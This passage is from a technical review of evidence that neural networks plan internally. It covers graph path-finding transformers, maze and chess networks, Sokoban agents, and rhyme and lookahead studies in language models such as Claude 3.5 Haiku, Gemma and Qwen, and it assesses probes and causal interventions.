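Once a network can write the backward trace, Xu and colleagues' implicit chain of thought removes the trace's tokens one at a time, starting with the first. For the nine-node star, the network initially writes 8, 4, 7, 3. When the 8 is removed, the network must start with 4, which takes one lookup inside the forward pass. When the 4 is also removed, it must start with 7, which takes two lookups. Finally, it must produce 3 directly, which takes three.

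Each stage adds only one lookup to a computation the network already performs, a curriculum that fixed-length star graphs don't provide. With two branches, the method worked up to branch length 6, so the network learned to trace back five steps in a single pass.

That is less than its depth allows, since eight layers could climb back seven steps from the goal, enough for length 8. Depth also cannot explain why the method got no further than length 3 with three or more branches, because the climb takes the same number of steps however many branches there are. The network may lack capacity in some other way, as Xu and colleagues suggest. Or, instead of climbing, the two-branch network may follow one branch and find the answer by elimination, which would not work with more branches.

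## How good is the evidence that these networks plan?

A network can also get right answers through shortcuts, so to show that it plans, researchers have to look inside it and say what they expect to find. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets those plans influence its actions.

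Recent definitions of planning in language models focus on causation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a model plans for a word only if its internal representation of that word causes it to output the word later and to first output other words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses two similar conditions, and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gives causal criteria that can also classify a forward pass as improvisation.

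The condition about the later word fits path-finding badly. The tree network starts a new climb after every step, so what it computed earlier about a node two steps ahead may not be what causes it to output that node later. The other condition fits well, because a path-finding network should choose its first step based on the steps that follow.

Taken together, these definitions suggest four tests. The 16-node tree with root 8 and goal 9, where the path is 8, 12, 5, 0, 9, shows what each involves:

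1. The network represents later steps before it makes the first move. Its activations contain 5 and 0, or at least the fact that 9 lies below 12, before it outputs 12.
2. Changing that representation changes the move in the way the explanation predicts. In this tree, layer 4 writes 12 into the last position. If a researcher pastes in a layer 4 output that writes 3, the root's other child, the network should move to 3.
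3. The network compares alternatives, so it works out something about both 3 and 12 before choosing.
4. The behaviour holds on problems the network has not seen, preferably ones where the obvious shortcuts fail.

Internal planning, as defined at the start, requires only the first two tests. A network that works back up a tree from the goal uses facts about later steps without ever having to compare anything. The fourth test guards against memorised answers and shortcuts.

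| Network | Represents later steps | Changing them changes the move | Compares alternatives | Works on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb in trees, Brinkmann and colleagues | Yes: causal scrubbing supports one ancestor per layer, up to five edges | Partly: register tokens from another tree spoil long paths | Not needed: each node has one parent | Yes: 99.7% of new trees, all of the training size |
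| Path merging, Saparov and colleagues | Yes: the traced copying operations depend on nodes further along | Partly: altering key attention weights lowers the answer's score | Unclear: every node has a set, but the final choice is unexplained | Yes in the training range, guessing well beyond it |
| Map built from the prompt, Cohen et al. | Partly: distances only | Untested | Probably: one head attends to all edges at the current node | Yes: 99.4% of new graphs |
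| Map stored in the weights, Khona and colleagues | Partly: distances only | Untested | Yes: a simplified rule scores every node | New pairs of nodes, same graph |
| Backward search in stars, Xu and colleagues | Weak: attention patterns only | Untested | Unclear | Yes, at the trained branch length |

The graph evidence is weakest on the second test. Most of these interventions damaged something and measured how much worse the network did, which shows that the network needed the information but not how it used it. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the output sharply by patching in a different goal, but that changes the problem itself and doesn't show how the network handles the steps in between. The published tests on trees don't include the swap from 12 to 3, although it should be easy to run.

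### Mazes with an edited map

Researchers have gone further with networks that solve mazes, play chess or push boxes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues made no interventions, and they called their evidence that the internal map plays a causal role "suggestive but incomplete". In their wider sweep, a linear probe could not recover the maze from some networks that solved mazes well, although it could from the very best ones. Their larger network did worst at the first fork, where planning matters most. It chose correctly there in 86.7% of forking mazes, but got at least 98% of every other kind of path token right.

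Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, then edited the internal map in two six-layer transformers. Each had about 19 million weights, and they solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. In the first layer, attention heads copy the two ends of each maze connection onto the semicolon that follows it. The researchers isolated these connections with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features. This let them switch a single connection on or off and check whether the transformer's route fitted the altered maze, using 200 examples per connection.

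Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In the network with a learned vector for each input position, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never worked. The failed removals are weak evidence about the map, though, because the researchers had to start each removal test with a maze that contained the extra connection, and this network already failed on inputs with more connections than it had seen in training. The network could still use an extra connection when the researchers switched one on internally, so its later layers seem to work from the stored map and not directly from the input.

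This is good causal evidence that the network computes its route from an internal map. But Spies and colleagues edited only the maze, not a planned route, so their experiment doesn't show whether the network works out later steps before the first one.

### Future moves in a chess network

The move-choosing network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network without the engine's external search, so it had to choose a move in one forward pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They count each player's move separately, so the third move is the first player's second move.

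For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then pasted activations from the changed board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, doing this at the third move's landing square cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

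One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing the single attention weight that carries this information, out of about 1.5 million in the network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend along the lines that a particular piece can move. When the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from reading its landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This suggests that the network also works out what the piece would do after landing there.

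The interventions are precise, but they break the look-ahead instead of redirecting it. The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, typically because the player sacrifices a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, a process they suggest calling search.

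*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) uses 609 puzzles, including ones where the chess network Leela gave about half its probability to each of two good lines. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. Some of this is automatic, because the probabilities have to add up to one. But the patch would not have this effect unless the patched line's third move had contributed to the score of its first move, so Leela seems to look ahead along both lines at once. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though a probe could read that move only slightly better than chance. He says he cannot tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

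Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later found, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, that Leela can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They converted the activations after each layer into move preferences. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output did not. The earlier tests gave similar results on these puzzles. The third move's square still had an outsized effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles Leela solved.

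The late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions had been lost. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering let the network solve 519 it had previously failed but made it fail 129 it had previously solved. The preference for safety is therefore a major cause of the failures, but it helps on some puzzles.

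Knowing that a network contains an algorithm therefore isn't enough to predict what the network will do, just as signs of path merging did not guarantee right answers in the networks Saparov and colleagues studied.

### Redirected plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks here are convolutional and recurrent, not transformers. They process the grid with small local filters, run the same layers three times before each move, and keep a memory between moves. They learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game.

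Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read from which direction the agent would next step onto each square, and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. Together these form a map of the planned route. To change the plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

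| Intervention | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers, with 200 levels of each type. The random probes are a noisy control because their success rates varied enormously between probes, but the gap is large. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they wrote in only the first step of the long route, and the agent's internal plan then followed the rest of it. This is the clearest case of researchers changing a plan and getting the predicted behaviour.

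The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists of examples where a probe shows a direct route that is later replaced by a feasible one. However, the plans did become more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, as we would expect if it were searching iteratively.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of this kind builds its plan. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. The researchers inspected them and found 59 that hold planned movements, which they call path channels. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box or the agent there will move right. Clearing the stored values of the path channels cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by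 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels cleared.

The filters between path channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, each direction's channel suppresses the others, and only the strongest stays active. When the researchers removed the filters that connect the "down" and "right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

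The network therefore does compare alternatives, though partly by which route is completed first. It usually chooses a short route because the route's two ends meet sooner, and the values in the channels do not reflect the small penalty per step that the agent received in training. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as an example of the learned internal optimiser that *Risks from Learned Optimization* described in 2019, with an internal objective that differs harmlessly from its training reward.

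The researchers found the same main components in four other trained networks. When they made the route-extending filters 1.4 times stronger, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level. That result is better evidence for the account of the mechanism than for generalisation, since the researchers had to adjust the weights.

Sokoban networks therefore do best on the four tests, but they can reuse the same weights many times, while a transformer has to build each step into a separate layer. However, Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a convolutional network without recurrence. Leela, a transformer, can use later moves in one forward pass, but nobody has rewritten its plan and predicted the move it would then make.

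### What probes and attention patterns can show

Researchers can check whether a probe is doing the computation itself by training another one on an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues' probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe therefore isn't doing all the computation itself, but this doesn't show that Leela uses the information it decodes. For instance, Cruz's probes could decode the opponent's moves, even though patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect.

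Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the Sokoban agent take a different action, either by editing the channels they had identified or by using probes. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and using the probes succeeded 20.7% of the time. For box movement, the rates were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. The researchers concluded that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

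A probe can also identify the wrong thing to edit. One of the maze transformers represented each connection with two features, one for that connection and one shared by all semicolons. Spies and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts to edit such networks with probes failed because changing a single direction disturbed both features.

Attention patterns have a similar weakness. A large attention weight means one position copied from another, but later layers may ignore what it copied. An expected pattern can also be missing even when the method works, as in Xu and colleagues' two-branch network. Attention is more useful as a first clue. In Leela, the weight linking the third move's square to the first move's was the largest in its head in 29.8% of puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues then zeroed it to test whether it mattered.

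### When an intervention misleads

Intervention results can also be misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. The effect also carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the answer hardly changed. The neurons held nearly the same values for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal the model relied on, not information specific to the question.

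Any experiment that sets activations to zero could have this problem. The planning studies partly avoid it. Jenner and colleagues got their main result by pasting in activations from a nearly identical board, so anything common to both boards stayed the same. Taufeeque and colleagues cleared only a channel's stored value and let the network recompute it from the current board, which kept the value closer to its normal range.

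A deeper worry is that interventions can activate dormant pathways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the reply that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for steering a network but less helpful for deciding whether it plans, because a researcher could steer it through a dormant pathway that plays no part in its ordinary choices. Better evidence comes from experiments that both insert and remove a plan. In Sokoban, writing a plan into the network redirects the agent, and clearing the plan makes the agent fail.

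### More than one explanation

Even flawless interventions might not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each one as a set of logic gates. They also tested two different algorithms by intervening on the network's internal states, and both passed perfectly in many different places in the network.

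The median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not resolve the ambiguity either.

Yavuz found a milder version of this in pretrained language models with about a billion weights or more. The test questions needed two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. Patching 12 neurons with activations from the first step usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba, or made the equivalent change in other questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 changed the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone. Yavuz identified these subsets from the models' scores and did not check them by generating text.

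XOR has only four possible inputs, too few to show which algorithm a network uses. Path-finding has far more, and researchers can design graphs on which rival methods give different answers. Méloux and colleagues also suggest checking that the parts an explanation leaves out don't matter. Causal scrubbing does some of this by also swapping activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

When several explanations of a network are valid, the claim that it uses a particular algorithm is weakened more than the claim that it plans. A path-finding network might climb from the goal under one explanation and merge reachable sets under another, but under both it uses later steps to choose the first one. The claim of planning would be seriously weakened only if an explanation that involves no later steps fitted the experiments equally well. For the tree network, such an explanation would have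 to account for why swapping in the right ancestor from an unrelated tree leaves the answer unchanged. It would have much less to account for in the star graphs, where the evidence is mainly attention patterns and accuracy.

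## Do language models look ahead in the same way?

Most of the networks in the graph experiments were trained only on graphs. Pretrained language models have billions of weights and dozens of layers, and are trained on many other tasks, but on star graphs they look only a few steps further ahead than networks with a million or so weights. The gain would be much larger if lookahead grew with size and general ability.

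### Star graphs, answered at once

Xu and colleagues wrote their star graphs out as text and asked language models for only the first node on the path. They fine-tuned five models, which means they trained each one further on this task. As with their small network, each run used a single branch length and number of branches. They trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on 10,000 graphs if the model had 7 or 8 billion weights and on 2,000 if it had 32 billion. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 graphs.

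As before, branch length does not include the centre. Xu and colleagues consider a length learned if, for at least one of five branch counts, the model beats guessing by a margin that chance would produce at most once in 100,000 tries.

| Model | Longest branches learned | Branch counts solved at that length (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 | all five |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 4 | all five |
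| Qwen 3-8B | 4 | all except 2 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 5 | 4 and 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | all except 4 |

When the branches were one node longer, every model did about as well as guessing at every branch count.

Model size helped much more with the number of branches than with their length. The network trained from scratch could not solve graphs with ten branches of length 3, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved them perfectly. But GPT-4o could handle branches only two nodes longer than the small network could. Graph size does not limit the larger models, because GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of length 5, which have 51 nodes, but failed on graphs with two branches of length 6, which have 13.

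The failures in the table follow no obvious pattern. GPT-4o solved length 5 with three branches and with five, but guessed with four. A method that works for ten branches should work for four, so difficulty alone can't explain this. Training probably produces the method in some runs but not others, as happened when Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of the same network. If so, repeating the runs might raise some of these limits by one node. Xu and colleagues accept that more examples might also help, but doubt it because performance drops so abruptly and more data did not fix the open models' failures.

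OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers only prompted it, with its written reasoning switched off. These are its skill scores, averaged over the five branch counts, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Branch length | No examples | Three solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

GPT-5.4 meets the researchers' criterion up to length 5 without examples and length 7 with them. At length 6 with ten branches, its score without examples corresponds to 25 right answers out of 100, one short of success. GPT-5.4 gets gradually worse as length increases, while the fine-tuned models drop from nearly perfect to guessing when one node is added.

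The prompted models also had a small advantage. They had to put the answer inside a pair of tags, so they output a few tokens before it, which a network might use as register tokens. The fine-tuned models output only the number.

### Further at test time than in training

Xu and colleagues tested each model on branch lengths from 3 to 10, using the version fine-tuned on the hardest setting that model had solved. Qwen 3-32B, trained only on length 5, stayed above chance up to length 8. GPT-4o, also trained on length 5, did so up to length 9, although the paper's abstract gives eight as the overall limit. Performance fell as the branches got longer, and Qwen 2.5-7B did not succeed beyond its training length.

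Models trained directly on lengths 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing. A model can therefore carry out a search of a given length that it cannot learn from examples of that length. This fits the researchers' other finding, that models easily solve much longer branches when their training includes the written trace.

The wrong answers suggest how the models search. Suppose the branch is 1, 3, 7, 4, 8, with the start at 1 and the goal at 8. A model that has learned to step back exactly twice would go from 8 to 4 to 7 and answer 7, which is on the right branch but is not the first step. Xu and colleagues call this an on-path error, and 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's mistakes were of this kind. A model that had only learned to name a neighbour of the start would answer 3 or the first node of another branch, and models stuck at that stage made no on-path errors.

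The errors look like backward chaining that stops too soon, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the formula printed in the paper classifies errors as on-path by comparing a distance with the number of branches, though the branch length seems intended. Applied literally to graphs with ten short branches, it would also count many nodes on wrong branches. Second, the share of on-path errors was lower in more capable models. Xu and colleagues guess that these models learn several strategies at once. The researchers examined attention only in the network they trained from scratch, so their evidence about the language models' method comes entirely from the models' answers.

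### Chains of facts

Researchers have also tested whether models can combine several facts without writing out the steps. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Redwood Research built a set of such questions from facts that models can already recall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-step questions and 7% of the three-step ones correctly. It did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so newer models do not always improve on older ones.

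A model may get a multi-step question right because the first and last items often occur together in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tests models without the questions where this might have happened. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Both kinds of question have the same number of steps, so step count is a poor guide to what a model can do with stored facts.

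Where the facts are stored also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models could not combine two new facts learned from separate documents during fine-tuning. They could when both facts appeared in the same training document or prompt, or when they had learned one of them in pretraining. A star graph is an easier case because all its edges are in the prompt, so the models' trouble with long branches must come from something other than retrieving facts from the weights.

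*Omanic* (2026) separates knowing the facts from combining them. Models that got every individual fact right still answered only about 60% of the combined questions correctly when they had to respond immediately. Writing out their reasoning helped models most when they knew all the facts, and hardly at all when they had three of them wrong.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tests the idea that written reasoning helps because it adds serial steps. Across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, written reasoning helped a great deal on problems with long chains of dependent steps, as expected. The paper found little support for its other prediction, that written reasoning would be useless or harmful on problems without such chains. The one clear loss was 28.7 percentage points, for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on a coding benchmark that the paper had not put in its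 shallowest class.

Redwood Research has proposed measuring models by the time a person would need to solve the same mathematics problems. The measure is the estimated time that a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school competition, would need for problems that a model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately. The scale is rough because Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times.

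Newer models answer noticeably longer chains without writing out intermediate steps, so these figures describe particular models, not a fixed limit. They also measure something narrower than planning, because a chain of facts has no branches to choose between.

### Inside models that stack blocks

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for lookahead inside language models on Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which the player rearranges piles of coloured blocks, one block at a time, to match a given arrangement. If the goal is to put the grey block on the black one, and the white block is on top of the grey one, the white block has to move first.

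They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on 567 puzzles with the shortest solution written out. The hardest puzzles had six blocks and took six steps, or three moves, since picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps. On these, the models produced a fully correct plan 61% and 63% of the time. The researchers then analysed 400 puzzles of this size that the models had solved.

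At the last token before each choice, the output of the middle-layer attention heads often already pointed to the right block. The heads drew mainly on the goal arrangement and the most recent steps. At step one, a probe could also predict the block in step six with an accuracy of 0.51, and predictions of a given step became more accurate as the model got closer to it.

Some of the 0.51 may not come from planning, even though it seems well above chance for six colours. The sixth step is always the place where the last block lands, and the prompt describes the finished arrangement, so the goal alone could narrow down the answer. The figure is also the maximum over many probes, each trained on 320 puzzles and tested on 80, which tends to inflate it.

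To get causal evidence, Men and colleagues cut off attention to the blocks named in all earlier steps, then restored it one step at a time. Restoring step two raised the probability of the right answer at step six by 0.24, and restoring step three raised the probability at step five by 0.46. They conclude that the model is not greedy, meaning it doesn't prepare only for the next step. But a greedy model would also need to know the earlier moves, because they determine where the blocks are now. The test shows that the model uses its past steps, but not that it had worked out step six when it wrote step two.

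Xu and colleagues avoided Blocksworld because simple heuristics can do fairly well on it. Probe results on Blocksworld are therefore weaker evidence of lookahead than similar results on star graphs would be.

### Two lookups in a production model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a short chain of lookups in much more detail. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models at the time. Like Dai and colleagues, they used circuit tracing. Their transcoder had 30 million features. They then tested each graph of contributing features by changing those features in the original model.

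When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is close to a test that the tree experiments lacked, where a researcher replaces one intermediate step and correctly predicts the new answer. But the path has only two edges, and the model stores them in its weights, while a star graph's edges are given in the prompt. The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step one. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases come from that quarter.

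### Choosing the rhyme first

The same researchers asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to write most of the line before choosing a word that both rhymed and made sense.

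When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature from another poem, Haiku wrote lines that ended in "green", even though it did not rhyme. These interventions worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by helping to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

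The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One of their published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% may be slightly too high, or the feature may represent the animal more than the word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some features, or Haiku may not always plan.

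This is strong evidence that Haiku passes the first two of the four tests for planning. It represents a later word, and changing that word predictably changes the steps leading to it. The evidence that it compares alternatives is weaker. Two candidate words were active together, but nothing shows that Haiku worked out how a line ending in each would go.

### Do other models do this, and does size matter?

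Haiku's weights are private, so other researchers turned to open models. They soon disagreed, partly because they intervened at different places.

In *What's the plan?*, Jim Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. This usually switched the rhyme of the second line about as reliably as the model rhymed without this change.

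They also checked whether the words in between led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the last word again. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, and after the intervention, every model chose a word from the new rhyme family more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present even in models with 1 billion weights. They found it weaker in small models and stronger after instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests.

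All 23 models responded to the change at the last word of the first line. Only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two of Google's open models, also responded clearly at the line break. The model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, so changing that word's representation is rather like patching a different goal into a path-finding network. It sets a new problem but doesn't show when the network solves it.

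Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this difference directly. They pasted activations from a prompt with one rhyme into a prompt with another, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line took the pasted rhyme. These are some of their results when they replaced all the layers at once:

| Model | Pasted at the last word | Pasted at the line break |
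|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families, and did so more easily in larger models. Only Gemma-3-27B used this information. The other models attend to the earlier rhyme word while they write, so they may determine the rhyme late. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads carry nearly all of it. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, so the exact values are uncertain, but the small sample can't explain the difference between 67% and 2%.

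Gemma2 9B responds at the line break, while the 70-billion-weight Llama has no plan there, so size alone does not produce one. Ma and Rui do not establish what sets the Gemma models apart. Their measure covers only the final rhyme, so it cannot show whether a model that stores the rhyme at the line break also prepares for it in the words between.

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for that preparation in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an", because the next word will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-weight model reliably wrote "an" when it should.

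Transcoders revealed features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the right article less likely in the "an" cases, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely. Even the mid-sized models, which often failed, had some of these features. Changing the features had hardly any effect in the "a" cases, probably because a model can write "a" by default.

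The same models planned much less when writing couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of poetry made them retrieve the rhyme from the first line. Steering the rhyme features changed the final word in about 40% of cases for the larger models, which rhymed only about 60% of the time even without steering. But the steered line did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models choose a rhyme ahead of time but do little to prepare for it.

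This conflicts with the claim that such planning is universal, but the two studies used different tests. Maar and colleagues compared the rate of the intended rhyme with chance, so a slight shift in the wording was enough. Hanna and Ameisen steered the model towards a new rhyme and, with the steering still on, required the line to suit that rhyme better than the original line did. A weak effect could fail this second test. The larger models did shift in the right direction on it, and sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night". Together, the studies suggest that planning increases gradually with model size, and that models develop the ability to choose a later word before the ability to write towards it.

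### Preparing for tokens that come later

Couplets were chosen because they require a particular later word. To see whether models prepare for later words in ordinary text, *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model's activations can predict words further ahead. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position that doesn't help predict the next word but will help later. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next word also happen to help with later words, so the model does no extra computation.

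The researchers distinguished pre-caching from breadcrumbs by changing the training. Normally, an error at a later token adjusts the computation at earlier positions that fed into it. Their "myopic training" cuts that connection, so each position learns only from its own prediction. This should make models clearly worse if they rely on pre-caching. It made little difference in GPT-2, which favours breadcrumbs. Performance dropped more in bigger models, which suggests that they do prepare for later tokens to some extent. Transformers also learned to pre-cache on an artificial task that can be solved only that way.

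*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines individual features in Google's Gemma 2. It estimates how much each feature developed because of later tokens, then trains a linear map to predict words up to five places further ahead. The features that training had shaped for later tokens contributed less to these predictions than ordinary features did. This is again what the breadcrumbs explanation predicts, though a linear map, like any simple probe, can miss information.

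Ma and Rui's probe results are consistent with this. On general text, their probes became steadily less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Yet probes at the line break did far better at predicting the rhyme word, which came eight tokens later on average. Averages over ordinary text can therefore hide preparation that happens only where the text requires it.

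The same contrast appears in networks trained from scratch. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compares networks trained on sequences from a formal grammar with networks trained to find paths through graphs. Before the first output, the grammar networks' computations carried information mostly about the next few tokens, while the path-finding networks' computations carried information about tokens much further along the path. How far ahead a network prepares seems to depend heavily on what its task rewards.

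### Tokens ahead and steps ahead

Planning a rhyme eight tokens ahead is a different problem from finding a path to a goal eight nodes away. To have a rhyme ready at the line break, a model has to identify the sound of the last word and then find a word that shares that sound and fits the poem. A longer line doesn't add steps, but each extra node in a star graph adds a lookup that can't start until the previous one has finished.

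The article task is similar. The model can infer "accountant" from "financial records", and "an" from "accountant". It only needs to know whether one later word takes "a" or "an", and the sentence has already made that word the obvious choice. Star graphs are hard because rival candidates stay plausible for several steps, which doesn't happen here.

A model also has more room for error in a poem. Many openings can lead to "rabbit", and a model that starts badly can still recover before the end of the line, so even a vague preference for certain words can help. In a star graph, only one first step is right, and a model that takes a wrong one can't reach the goal unless it turns back. A shift in probability that would count as planning in a couplet would therefore be close to failure in a star graph.

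Ordinary training also lets a model predict a later word without planning for it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an", and the model can then predict "accountant". The correct path helps a network learning star graphs in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from the words they generated.

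## How far can findings from toy planners be generalised?

Results on small networks could carry over to language models in two ways. Language models might use the same algorithms, or the same tasks might be hard for them to learn. The second claim has better support, partly because researchers can test it by training a model and measuring its accuracy, without examining its internals.

### Does the difficulty of learning carry over?

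Saparov and colleagues make the main argument that findings from toy planners generalise. They argue that their balanced graphs, which they can generate without limit, are better suited to teaching search than any collection of ordinary text. A network's performance after training on these graphs should therefore give an estimated "upper bound" on how well transformers can learn to search, and a network that fails with ideal data is unlikely to succeed with worse data.

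This is a good argument about data, but the training loss also matters, and theirs covered only the next node on the path. In pretraining, a language model has to predict every token, including the ones that describe the problem. Trainin and colleagues got networks to solve star graphs by adding the graph's tokens to the loss. The upper bound therefore applies to a training objective that ordinary pretraining doesn't use.

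Ordinary text also looks very different from a list of number pairs. To test whether this matters, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", with each word and punctuation mark as a token. Given a starting fact and a statement to prove, the network had to produce the next step of the proof. Training went much as before. Larger problems were harder to learn, which showed most clearly in the amount of computation needed.

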